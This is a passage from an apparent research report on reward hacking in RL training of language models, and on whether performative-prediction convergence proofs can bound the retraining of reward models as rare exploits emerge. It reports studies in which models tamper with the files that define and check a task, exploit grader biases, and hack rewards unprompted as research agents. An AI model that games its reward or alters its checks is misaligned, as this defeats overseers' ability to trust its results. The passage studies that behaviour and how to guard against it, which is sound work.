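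*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. With a KL penalty added at a coefficient of 0.001, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

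Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Among the hardest questions it answered correctly on a school mathematics benchmark, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Their claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model is less well supported. It rests partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token on average, for 16 responses to each of two problems. A response can have low perplexity and still be very improbable as a whole. At a perplexity of 1.4, a particular 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶.

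Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their base models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. Some of the models were trained with ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, which combines a KL penalty with reference resets. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. In all eight comparisons, the trained model lost more questions than it gained. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base model also reached 100%.

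These losses imply that either real training departs from the ideal formula or learning some questions damages performance on others. Wu and colleagues prove that if the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the exact KL-penalised policy can never lower the chance of success in k attempts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes one possible departure from the formula, an exponential loss of coverage that can occur even with a KL penalty and while the average reward rises.

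The strongest evidence for novelty comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They designed new puzzles, inspired by an old factory-building game, in a programming syntax that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Training with a pass-or-fail reward stalled because no attempt received any reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the final model solved every test problem.

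No successes in 128 attempts still allows a success probability of up to 2.3% per problem, so the result does not prove that the solutions had negligible probability under the base model. It does show that a model can learn without early success when partial credit helps the policy move from common outputs to rare ones. A proxy that rewards incomplete versions of an exploit could have the same effect.

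Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a similar expansion in agents that use tools over several rounds. The trained agent's lead over the base model widened as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw. Zhai attributes this to several rounds of interaction allowing combinations of steps that repeated sampling cannot recover.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the right response is to switch tools. This let them set exactly how rare the right response was. They then used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO makes a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The best predictor of learning was the expected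 number of groups containing at least one success from the rare response, calculated before training. The chance of learning was about 10% with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the original data, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced its small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had found before.

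If the same threshold held for an exploit with probability 10⁻⁶, a developer would need about 35 million attempts for even odds. The experiment's standard runs used 102,400 attempts, and a real run of that size would probably never encounter the exploit, whereas the ideal formula would immediately raise its probability to 2.2%. This protection comes from limited search and weakens as budgets grow. The threshold also varied with the training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so the figure is only a rough guide.

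In the same experiment, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same settings could differ this much, with one learning none of the rules and the other learning all nine. This is a problem for the sensitivity bound because a proxy then doesn't determine a single distribution D(θ). D(θ) could be defined as an average over many possible runs, but a developer usually sees only one of them.

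### How rare are exploits before training?

Exploits in larger models also depend on what the model already does. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic task that a model can pass either by solving it or by tampering with the files that define and check it. Only two of eight models learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved tampering. Tampering was still close to zero before reinforcement learning began, but two of the models reached peak tampering rates of 80–90% during training, and one of them reached 96% in the final test. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after this fine-tuning.

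Developers often use the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty. If that model was trained on contaminated data, it already assigns more probability to the exploit, so the penalty does less to discourage it.

Whether and when training finds an exploit depends on more than its prior probability. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded the point at which at least half of all attempts used one. Some models that exploited more at the start took longer to reach this point. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two planted grader biases went unexploited throughout standard training. The paper attributes this to the rarity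 of the outputs the biases favoured and conjectures that longer training would find them.

Finished models exploit proxies at measurable rates. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks each and found 105 unprompted exploits in 646 sessions, about 16%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with more reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9%, respectively, and warns against generalising such figures beyond the particular tasks and tools. Classifying each output as an exploit or not gives a chi-squared divergence of about 3 between the two models. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between their full output distributions on these tasks is at least that large.

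A per-attempt rate can also hide how exploits recur within a session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover an exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The exploit's probability in the first game is therefore a poor estimate of its probability in the tenth.

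### What happens when the reward model is retrained

The four-round experiments of Wolf and colleagues come closest to the process in the theorems. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the model that stood in for human raters had 7 billion. In the first round, true scores collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at similar distances.

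A KL divergence of 200 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least e²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The sensitivity bound would have to cover a divergence this large, because a proxy that gives every output the same score would leave the ideal policy at its starting point. No useful ε can cover it, yet retraining improved the results. The experiment is good evidence that the chi-squared condition is far from necessary. It doesn't show convergence to a stable proxy, since some overoptimisation remained and the distributions of proxy and true scores still drifted apart at large distances in every round.

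Rounds of retraining may also be too slow. *CoRe* (2026) studied a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's outputs had moved outside the reward model's training distribution and clustered where scores were uniformly high but no longer reflected quality. CoRe therefore refits the reward model continually on the generator's current output. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) similarly updates the reward model at each training step when training language models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a separate language model looks for new patterns of exploitation during training and turns them into penalties.

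These methods shorten the time an exploit is rewarded, but they depend on someone or something recognising it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see. Retraining would then have reached a stable point at which the policy still exploits the evaluator.

### Penalising with chi-squared instead

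Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with chi-squared in the penalty itself. They apply it to the policy's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state and action). Their starting point is a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 on the behaviour of a base policy. For any policy whose occupancy measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the base policy's, they prove that

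(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and χ² compares the new occupancy measure with the base one.

One way to derive the bound is to split the standardised proxy reward into ρ times the standardised true reward plus an error. The error has variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) under the new policy. As in the convergence proof, applying this inequality requires dividing by the old probability. The theorem explicitly assumes absolute continuity.

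For the exploit that rose from one in a million to 2.2%, χ² was 464. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to improve by more than 9.4 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement in true reward. Maximising the proxy reward minus σ̃√((1 − ρ²)χ²) therefore penalises such moves heavily and moves outside the support infinitely.

In practice the ratio of the two policies' occupancies is unknown, so Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the penalty from the output of a classifier trained to tell the policies' behaviour apart. The classifier's estimates are finite, so the method penalises new behaviour heavily instead of strictly banning it. They tested the method in five environments, including a simulated pandemic and RLHF. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

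| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

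In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalising occupancy instead of actions. A penalty on actions misses how small differences in each insulin dose add up to very different blood sugar levels. In the traffic, pandemic and gridworld environments, moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy helps less than the next step, replacing KL with chi-squared. In traffic, though, a KL penalty on actions already achieves most of the gain over the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24, so chi-squared is not always better. The figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not identify without the true reward.

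For retraining, the chi-squared penalty has a further advantage that the paper does not discuss. Consider single outputs and a penalty of λχ², without the square root. An original calculation gives the best policy as

π(y) = π₀(y) × [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2λ)],

where r̄ is the average reward under the base model and the bracket must not be negative. Probabilities now grow in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. With λ = 0.5, the one-in-a-million exploit with an advantage of 5 rises to six in a million.

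This response also satisfies the chi-squared theorem's assumptions on D for every pair of proxies, however rare the outputs on which they disagree. With scores between 0 and 1 and squared error, the contraction factor is 1/(2λ − 1), which is below 1 when λ is above 1. But optimisation is again weak when λ is this large, because at λ = 1 no output can become more than 1.5 times as likely as under the base model.

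## Can a distance that stays finite carry the convergence proof?

When developers cannot penalise new behaviour, a sensitivity bound has to stay finite even if the retrained model produces outputs that never occurred before. Wasserstein-1 and total variation stay finite in this case, but whether a convergence proof can use them depends on how the proof measures the gap between two models.

### The Wasserstein proof

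Perdomo and colleagues compare two deployed models, θ and θ′. Retraining fits a model φ to D(θ) and a model φ′ to D(θ′), and E_θ denotes an average over D(θ). The proof has to show that φ and φ′ are closer together than θ and θ′ are.

Since φ minimises the average loss on D(θ), strong convexity makes the loss at φ′ higher by at least (γ/2)‖φ − φ′‖². Strong convexity also keeps the loss at φ above the tangent at φ′ by at least the same amount. Adding these two inequalities gives

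(φ − φ′) · E_θ[∇ℓ(z; φ′)] ≤ −γ‖φ − φ′‖².

On D(θ′) the best fit is φ′ itself, so the start of a step towards φ cannot reduce the average loss:

(φ − φ′) · E_θ′[∇ℓ(z; φ′)] ≥ 0.

Let s(z) = (φ − φ′) · ∇ℓ(z; φ′), the slope that data point z contributes in the direction from φ′ to φ. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

γ‖φ − φ′‖² ≤ E_θ′[s(z)] − E_θ[s(z)].

The right side compares two averages of one function, and the proof uses the distance between the distributions only here. By joint smoothness, s changes by at most β‖φ − φ′‖ per unit of change in z. Carrying probability mass over a distance d therefore changes the average of s by at most β‖φ − φ′‖d per unit of mass. With the cheapest transport plan, the whole difference is at most β‖φ − φ′‖ W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)), which the sensitivity bound limits to β‖φ − φ′‖ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing both sides by γ‖φ − φ′‖ leaves

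‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

The threshold εβ/γ = 1 has little to do with support. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the required precision. In the paper's hard cases each model puts all the data at one point, but the result also holds for normal distributions, which all have the same support.

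### Total variation instead

Changing one line of the proof gives a total-variation version. Instead of limiting how fast s changes with the data, suppose that the gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) never exceeds M in length. Then s always lies between −M‖φ − φ′‖ and M‖φ − φ′‖, and shifting a fraction TV of the probability can change its average by at most 2M‖φ − φ′‖ × TV. It follows that

‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ (2M/γ) TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (2Mε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖,

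where ε now limits total variation per unit of change in the model. The first inequality holds even if D(θ) and D(θ′) have no output in common, since TV is then 1. The loss no longer has to change smoothly with the data. However, M can be finite only if the set of models is bounded, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit.

This theorem is an original derivation, but its ingredients have been published. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) proves that the best decision moves by at most a constant times the total variation between two distributions. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* assumes total-variation sensitivity and a loss bounded by ℓmax in absolute value. It studies small gradient steps instead of full refits and sets no upper limit on ε, but it guarantees only an approximately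 stable model. With exact gradients, the long-run average of the squared gradient norm is at most 16ℓmax²ε². *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) makes similar assumptions but studies an algorithm that seeks low performative risk instead of retraining.

The constant 2M is often larger than the proof requires. It can be replaced by R, the largest difference between the gradients of any two outputs at the same model, which makes the factor Rε/γ. Suppose a grader gives every report the same score θ, with loss ½(θ − y)², where the true value y is 1 for honest reports, 0.6 for padded ones and 0 for exploits. With equal numbers of honest and padded reports, the best score is 0.8. If exploits then make up 1% of reports, the best score falls to 0.792. Here R and γ are both 1, so the bound on the change is 0.01, and the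 actual change is 0.008.

The new version is the 2020 argument with every two different outputs placed one unit apart, since Wasserstein-1 then equals total variation.

The condition r = Rε/γ < 1 still restricts novelty. The first refit can change behaviour completely, but the inequalities above limit the change in behaviour at the nth refit to at most rⁿ⁻¹ in total variation. With r = 0.5, the limit is 50% at the second refit and 6.25% at the fifth. An optimiser that moves a tenth of its reports to a new exploit after every refit cannot satisfy the assumption.

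### Why total variation fails for predictions

Just before it divides by a density, the proof in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* has the inequality

γ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖²_f ≤ M ∫ |f⁺ − g⁺| · |p_g − p_f| dz.

We have to replace |f⁺ − g⁺| with its largest value to get total variation out of the integral. Strong convexity controls only the average on the left, which can be much smaller. For example, if two graders differ by 1 on one report in a million and agree on the rest, their largest gap is 1 and their root-mean-square gap is 0.001.

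An original counterexample shows that this problem has no technical fix. Suppose a rare kind of report always makes up a fraction q of all reports, and the grader predicts the probability that such a report is sound. Writers who expect a high score become careless, so the true probability is one minus the prediction. If the first prediction is 0.2, retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. If two graders' predictions for these reports differ by u, the total variation between the distributions they induce is qu. The distance between the graders is at least √q·u, so the total-variation bound holds with ε = √q, which is 0.001 when q is one in a million. The theorem's other assumptions also hold, with M, γ and C all equal to 1, and no new output ever appears. A chi-squared bound excludes this example because its ε would have to be at least 4.

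### A symmetric replacement for chi-squared

A different finite divergence does work for predictions. Dividing the squared difference between the densities by their sum, instead of by p_f alone, gives a quantity called triangular discrimination,

T = ∫ (p_g − p_f)²/(p_f + p_g) dz,

which always lies between 0 and 2. If 1% of reports are exploits that had never occurred before, and the other reports keep their proportions, T is about 0.01005.

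The following argument is also original. The inequality in the last section remains true if f and g swap roles, and adding the two versions gives

γ(‖f⁺ − g⁺‖²_f + ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖²_g) ≤ 2M ∫ |f⁺ − g⁺| · |p_g − p_f| dz.

Multiplying and dividing by √(p_f + p_g) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we find that the integral is at most √T times the square root of the bracket on the left. One factor cancels, as in the chi-squared proof. If T ≤ ε‖f − g‖² for every pair of proxies and the norm ratio is at most C, retraining multiplies distances by at most

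√(2Cε) M/γ.

An output that only one of the two deployments produces now counts in the average, so the step that failed under chi-squared is valid. T never exceeds chi-squared in either order, so any distribution map that satisfies the chi-squared bound also satisfies this one with the same ε, though the resulting factor can be up to √2 times as large. Since T is at most four times squared Hellinger, a bound on squared Hellinger also works.

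The divergence is now finite, but the average distance between proxies still gives rare outputs almost no weight. In the earlier example, an exploit with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ rose to 1% after its score changed by 0.5. Replacing chi-squared with T lowers the required ε from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10⁷ and the contraction factor from 20 million to about 9,000, still far above 1. If the graders disagree only about an exploit that is absent from the base distribution, no ε is large enough under either.

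### Assumptions about outputs nobody has seen

Perdomo and colleagues require smoothness on the union of the supports of all the distributions D(θ), and Anagnostides and colleagues state their assumptions on the same set. M is likewise a maximum over every output that any model could lead to. The convergence proofs no longer require the distributions to overlap, but they do require assumptions about how the loss behaves on outputs that have never appeared.

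An estimate of M from past data can be far too low. Suppose a grader predicts θx from one feature x, with loss ½(θx − y)². The gradient is x(θx − y), which never exceeds 1 if θ, x and y lie between 0 and 1. If an exploit has x = 20, the gradient can reach 400, at θ = 1 and y = 0.

The credit-scoring experiment of Perdomo and colleagues has the same difficulty. Applicants change their features in response to the model, which changes the smoothness of the loss. The researchers calculated part of β from the models that occurred during retraining instead of bounding it for all possible models. For the rest, they claim in their appendix that the gradient changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the data. But differentiating the gradient gives a term as large as ‖x‖‖θ‖/4, so an applicant with extreme enough features can exceed this limit. The sufficient condition is very cautious in any case.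 Only the smallest of four sensitivities, ε = 0.01, satisfied it, yet retraining converged at ε = 25 in a version with two features.

Moving the assumption from behaviour to the loss still helps because developers choose the loss. For logistic regression, the gradient is the prediction error times the feature vector, plus a regularisation term that is the same for every output. If developers scale every feature vector to length at most 1, R is at most 2 for all outputs, including ones nobody has thought of. ε is still unknown and depends on the people or models that respond.

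Researchers also assume overlap when they estimate how uncertain a retrained model is. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the Wasserstein theorem for convergence. To obtain confidence regions, they also assume that every D(θ) has positive density on a common space and that the log density changes at a bounded rate as θ changes. If an exploit rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred when θ moves by one unit, its log density changes by about 16.1, so the bound must be at least that large. An exploit that starts at probability zero violates the positive-density assumption.

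### Can the distance between outputs reflect harm?

The obvious ways to measure distance between text outputs are poor guides to harm. Changing one digit in a report of 10,000 characters can turn a true result into a false one. If we measure distance as the share of characters that differ, the two reports are 0.0001 apart. Suppose labellers catch the false result and change the true value from 1 to 0, and this changes the gradient by 1. Then β must be at least 10,000. The small distance reduces ε, but the large β offsets the reduction, so the contraction factor does not improve.

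A more suitable distance, drawn from the proof, is the largest difference over all models between the gradients that two outputs produce. With this distance, β is 1 by definition. The distance measures how much an output can affect the next refit, and it reflects harm only through the label. A forged report with the same features as an honest one is some distance from it if the labellers give it a different label. If they miss the forgery, the distance is zero, however much damage the report does.

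*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) defines sensitivity as the change in the average loss gradient, the quantity the Wasserstein proof needs, so it doesn't have to choose a distance between outputs. The paper notes that β may be impossible to verify when the distribution map is unknown, and it estimates the sensitivity constant from the largest value seen during retraining. This is a practical way to monitor retraining, but an estimate from past rounds doesn't cover an exploit that first appears in the next one.

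### How much exploit mass does each bound allow?

Suppose the proxy changes by h, and the new distribution gives probability m to an exploit that had probability zero. Each sensitivity bound then sets a limit on m:

- KL or chi-squared of new against old is infinite for every m > 0, so no finite bound allows any exploit mass.
- The exploit contributes m to triangular discrimination, so T ≤ εh² implies m ≤ εh².
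- The exploit contributes m/2 to squared Hellinger, so a bound of εh² implies m ≤ 2εh².
- Total variation is at least m, so a bound of εh implies m ≤ εh.
- If the exploit is at least a distance d from every old output, Wasserstein-1 is at least md, so a bound of εh implies m ≤ εh/d.

The table uses ε = 0.5 throughout, but ε has different units in different rows, so the useful comparison is how fast each limit shrinks as h shrinks.

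| Bound | Most exploit mass at h = 0.1 | Most exploit mass at h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared, new against old | 0 | 0 |
| Triangular discrimination ≤ εh² | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Squared Hellinger ≤ εh² | 1% | 0.01% |
| Total variation ≤ εh | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wasserstein-1 ≤ εh, exploit 1 unit away | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wasserstein-1 ≤ εh, exploit 10 units away | 0.5% | 0.05% |

A total variation bound allows the same mass to move to an exploit however strange it is, whereas a Wasserstein-1 bound allows less mass to move to distant exploits and more to nearby ones. The Wasserstein-1 bound would also allow every output to move if each moved by no more than εh.

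A uniform distribution on [θ, θ + 1] shows the difference between the linear and squared bounds. Raising θ by h, for h between 0 and 1, adds an interval of new outputs with probability h and removes an equal interval at the other end. KL and chi-squared are infinite for any such shift. Total variation and Wasserstein-1 both equal h, so both satisfy a linear bound with ε = 1. Squared Hellinger also equals h, and triangular discrimination equals 2h. For any fixed ε, both exceed εh² when h is small enough, so the squared bounds exclude this example too.

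A finite distance does not guarantee convergence here. If the model predicts the average outcome, each retraining adds ½ to θ. This update has a contraction factor of exactly 1, and the model and the data drift upwards forever.

Suppose instead that the outcomes are uniform on [θ/2, θ/2 + 1], for θ between 0 and 1. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the models converge to 1. Each refit adds outcomes that no earlier model produced, with total probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so KL is infinite every time. With loss ½(θ − y)², the Wasserstein theorem gives a contraction factor of 0.5, which is exactly the observed rate. The total-variation version gives a factor of 0.75 if it uses R, the spread of the gradients. If it uses the cruder constant 2M, the factor is 1.5, which is too large to guarantee convergence.

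### Moving mass before comparing densities

Some hybrid measures let mass move a short way before they compare densities. They build on another formula for KL, the largest value of

E_Q[φ] − ln E_P[e^φ]

over all bounded functions φ, where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. The function φ is called a discriminator. If Q contains an exploit that P never produces, raising φ at the exploit increases the first term at no cost to the second, so the maximum is infinite.

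An (f,Γ)-divergence allows only discriminators from a chosen class Γ. Pinto and Birmpa study functions that change by at most L per unit of distance, so a discriminator's value at an exploit can exceed its value at a familiar output by at most L times the distance between them. For the three kinds of report, with different kinds one unit apart, the divergence is Lm, which is 0.1 when L = 10 and m = 0.01.

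Under suitable conditions, the same number is the minimum, over all intermediate distributions, of the sum of two terms. The first is L times the Wasserstein-1 distance from Q to the intermediate distribution, and the second is the KL divergence between the intermediate distribution and P. The hybrid therefore can't exceed either the KL divergence between P and Q or L times their Wasserstein-1 distance. If the exploit's prior probability is 10⁻⁹, the KL divergence is 0.151, so the hybrid is at most 0.1 for L = 10 and at most 0.151 for L = 20.

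Pinto and Birmpa analyse how the best discriminator changes as L grows. They give conditions under which it approaches the KL discriminator when the new distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the old one. They treat disjoint supports separately, because no finite KL discriminator exists in that case. They suggest training a generative model with a small L while its outputs barely overlap with real data, then raising L, but they have not shown that this schedule is efficient.

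The hybrid can replace Wasserstein-1 in the proof for parameters. An original calculation shows this, assuming that the hybrid is at most εh² when the model changes by h. For small h, a scaled copy of the slope function s is an allowed discriminator, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the logarithmic term. This gives a contraction factor of R√(ε/2)/γ, which extends to large changes by splitting them into small ones. In the report example, the bound requires m ≤ εh²/L, so it allows new exploits, but only in very small amounts when h is small.

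In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu and colleagues smooth KL by letting one distribution move a limited distance before KL is computed, partly because Wasserstein-1 needs a lot of data in high dimensions. The Wasserstein radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. With smoothed KL, the chance that the predicted loss is too low for some decision falls exponentially with N, even for continuous distributions. The paper also constructs a continuous loss for which unsmoothed KL lacks this guarantee.

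Smoothing with a Wasserstein-1 allowance of δ can remove an exploit from the comparison if md ≤ δ, where m is the exploit's mass and d is its distance from familiar reports. If md is larger, some of the mass must remain and smoothed KL is still infinite. In the retraining proof, the mass that smoothing removes can still move the refitted model by βδ/γ in every round. Retraining with contraction factor r would then bring any two sequences of models to within βδ/(γ(1 − r)) of each other, but the distance between them may not shrink to zero. For β = γ = 1, δ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, this bound is 0.02.

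### Total-variation sensitivity in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It chooses the size of the sets using a separate calibration sample. The guarantee fails if deployment changes the data after calibration. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies whether the guarantee can hold on the distribution that a stable model induces.

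They measure sensitivity with total variation because it limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that the set contains the true answer. Suppose a model is within δ of the stable one and the calibration data come from its own deployment. With a target of 1 − α, coverage on the stable distribution is at least 1 − α − εδ. For a 90% target, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, that is at least 89%. The bound holds even if the stable model provokes outputs that are absent from the calibration data, because their total probability is at most εδ.

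Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the sample size needed for a given accuracy is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε)², which is 4 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 0.9. At ε ≥ 1, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible response without sometimes returning the set of all answers. Their proof uses two environments, one where the probability that the outcome is 1 is slightly above the prediction and one where it is slightly below. Samples from the two look almost the same after any deployment, but one environment has its stable point near 1 and the other near 0. The loss is squared error, for which the total-variation contraction factor Rε/γ also reaches 1 at ε = 1.

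One of their examples satisfies the assumption when the density of applicants' scores is bounded. A bank lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and receiving a loan changes the probability of repayment by λ. If the density never exceeds B, moving the cutoff by h changes the decision for at most a fraction Bh of applicants, so ε = λB. For λ = 0.2 and B = 3, ε is 0.6.

Their example of strategic behaviour needs a further assumption. Applicants with features x move to x + θ/(2c), where c is the cost of manipulation, and the paper takes ε to be the rate at which this response changes with the model. That is correct for Wasserstein-1, but total variation can be large even when the move is small. If x takes only whole-number values, two models whose shifts differ by 0.001 induce distributions with no value in common, so the total variation between them is 1. The bound holds if the features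 have a sufficiently smooth density, because a slight shift then leaves most of the distribution overlapping the original.

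## Does adding noise repair the bound?

Adding noise to a distribution can smooth its density, and a distribution with a smooth density still overlaps with a slightly shifted copy of itself. An analyst can add noise only in the calculation that compares the distributions, or developers can add it to the data they use to retrain the proxy. Noise may also come from the people and models that respond to the proxy, if their errors spread out their behaviour.

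### Blurring both distributions

The spread divergence of Zhang and colleagues adds the same independent noise to draws from both distributions and compares the results. Each resulting density is a convolution, which is an average of copies of the noise density centred on the original outcomes. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the noisy distributions share a support even if the originals have no outcomes in common. With Gaussian noise, the spread divergence is zero only if the originals are identical. *Towards Practical Non-Adversarial Distribution Matching* (2023) proves the same result for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

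The idea of adding noise comes partly from work on image generators. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that if two distributions lie on thin surfaces that only cross, KL is infinite in both directions however close the surfaces are. Adding noise makes the divergence finite, and it then falls as the surfaces get closer.

By the data-processing inequality, adding the same noise to two distributions cannot increase the f-divergence between them, so a small divergence after adding noise does not show that the original distributions were close. For example, two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point, with the points one unit apart, have a total variation distance of 1. After adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 to both, the total variation distance is about 0.04 and the KL divergence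 is 0.005. An analyst who is free to choose the noise can make almost any sensitivity constant look small.

Arjovsky and Bottou show how much a blurred value does reveal. If the noise has mean zero and variance V, and the blurred distributions fit inside a ball of diameter C, then

W₁(P, Q) ≤ 2√V + 2C√JS,

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence after blurring. Even if JS is almost zero, the originals may be up to two standard deviations of the noise apart. Sreekumar and colleagues bound the gap between KL with and without Gaussian smoothing, but no finite bound on that gap can cover a new exploit, for which the unsmoothed KL is infinite.

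### What the blur costs

For two points a distance s apart, blurred with standard deviation σ, KL is s²/(2σ²). Chi-squared plus one is the integral of p²/q, where p and q are the blurred densities. Completing the square in the exponent turns p²/q into another Gaussian density multiplied by exp(s²/σ²), so

χ² = exp(s²/σ²) − 1.

*ProxPI* (2026), a paper on sampling-based control, derives a formula for any two Gaussians that reduces to this one when the covariances are equal. *A note on the f-divergences between multivariate location-scale families* (2022) and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* give a different formula, which never exceeds 1. That formula cannot be right, because chi-squared is never smaller than KL, and KL grows without limit here. The note's own formula for higher-order divergences gives exp(s²/σ²) − 1.

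The last column of the table applies the result to an exploit. Familiar reports are all at one point, and 1% of reports move to an exploit one unit away. This makes chi-squared 0.01² times what it would be if all reports moved.

| Noise σ, for s = 1 | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Chi-squared if only 1% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.00017 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.0054 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10⁶ |

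Every divergence in the table would be infinite without noise. The divergences are modest when the noise is as wide as the move, but at a fifth of that width chi-squared is again too large to be useful, even if the exploit appears in only one report out of a hundred.

Gaussian noise does not always make chi-squared finite. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) states that chi-squared between two Gaussians is infinite if the first has at least twice the variance of the second, even though both have positive density everywhere. Suppose the old outputs all sit at one point and the new ones follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.9 gives the old outputs a variance of 0.81 and the new ones 1.81, so chi-squared is still infinite. Gaussian noise does make chi-squared finite if all outputs lie within a bounded range. Laplace noise, which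 Zhang and colleagues also allow, has heavier tails and gives a smaller chi-squared when outputs move far. For s = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, a calculation made for this report gives a chi-squared of about 780 with Laplace noise and 72 billion with Gaussian noise.

### Noise on paper and noise in the data

We learn little about retraining by adding noise only in the analysis, because the refitted proxy is the best fit to the real data, not the noised data. The counterexample in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* illustrates this. Deploying the line with slope 100u moves every input to 0.01u. The ideal prediction is always 3.75, and retraining makes u alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 forever.

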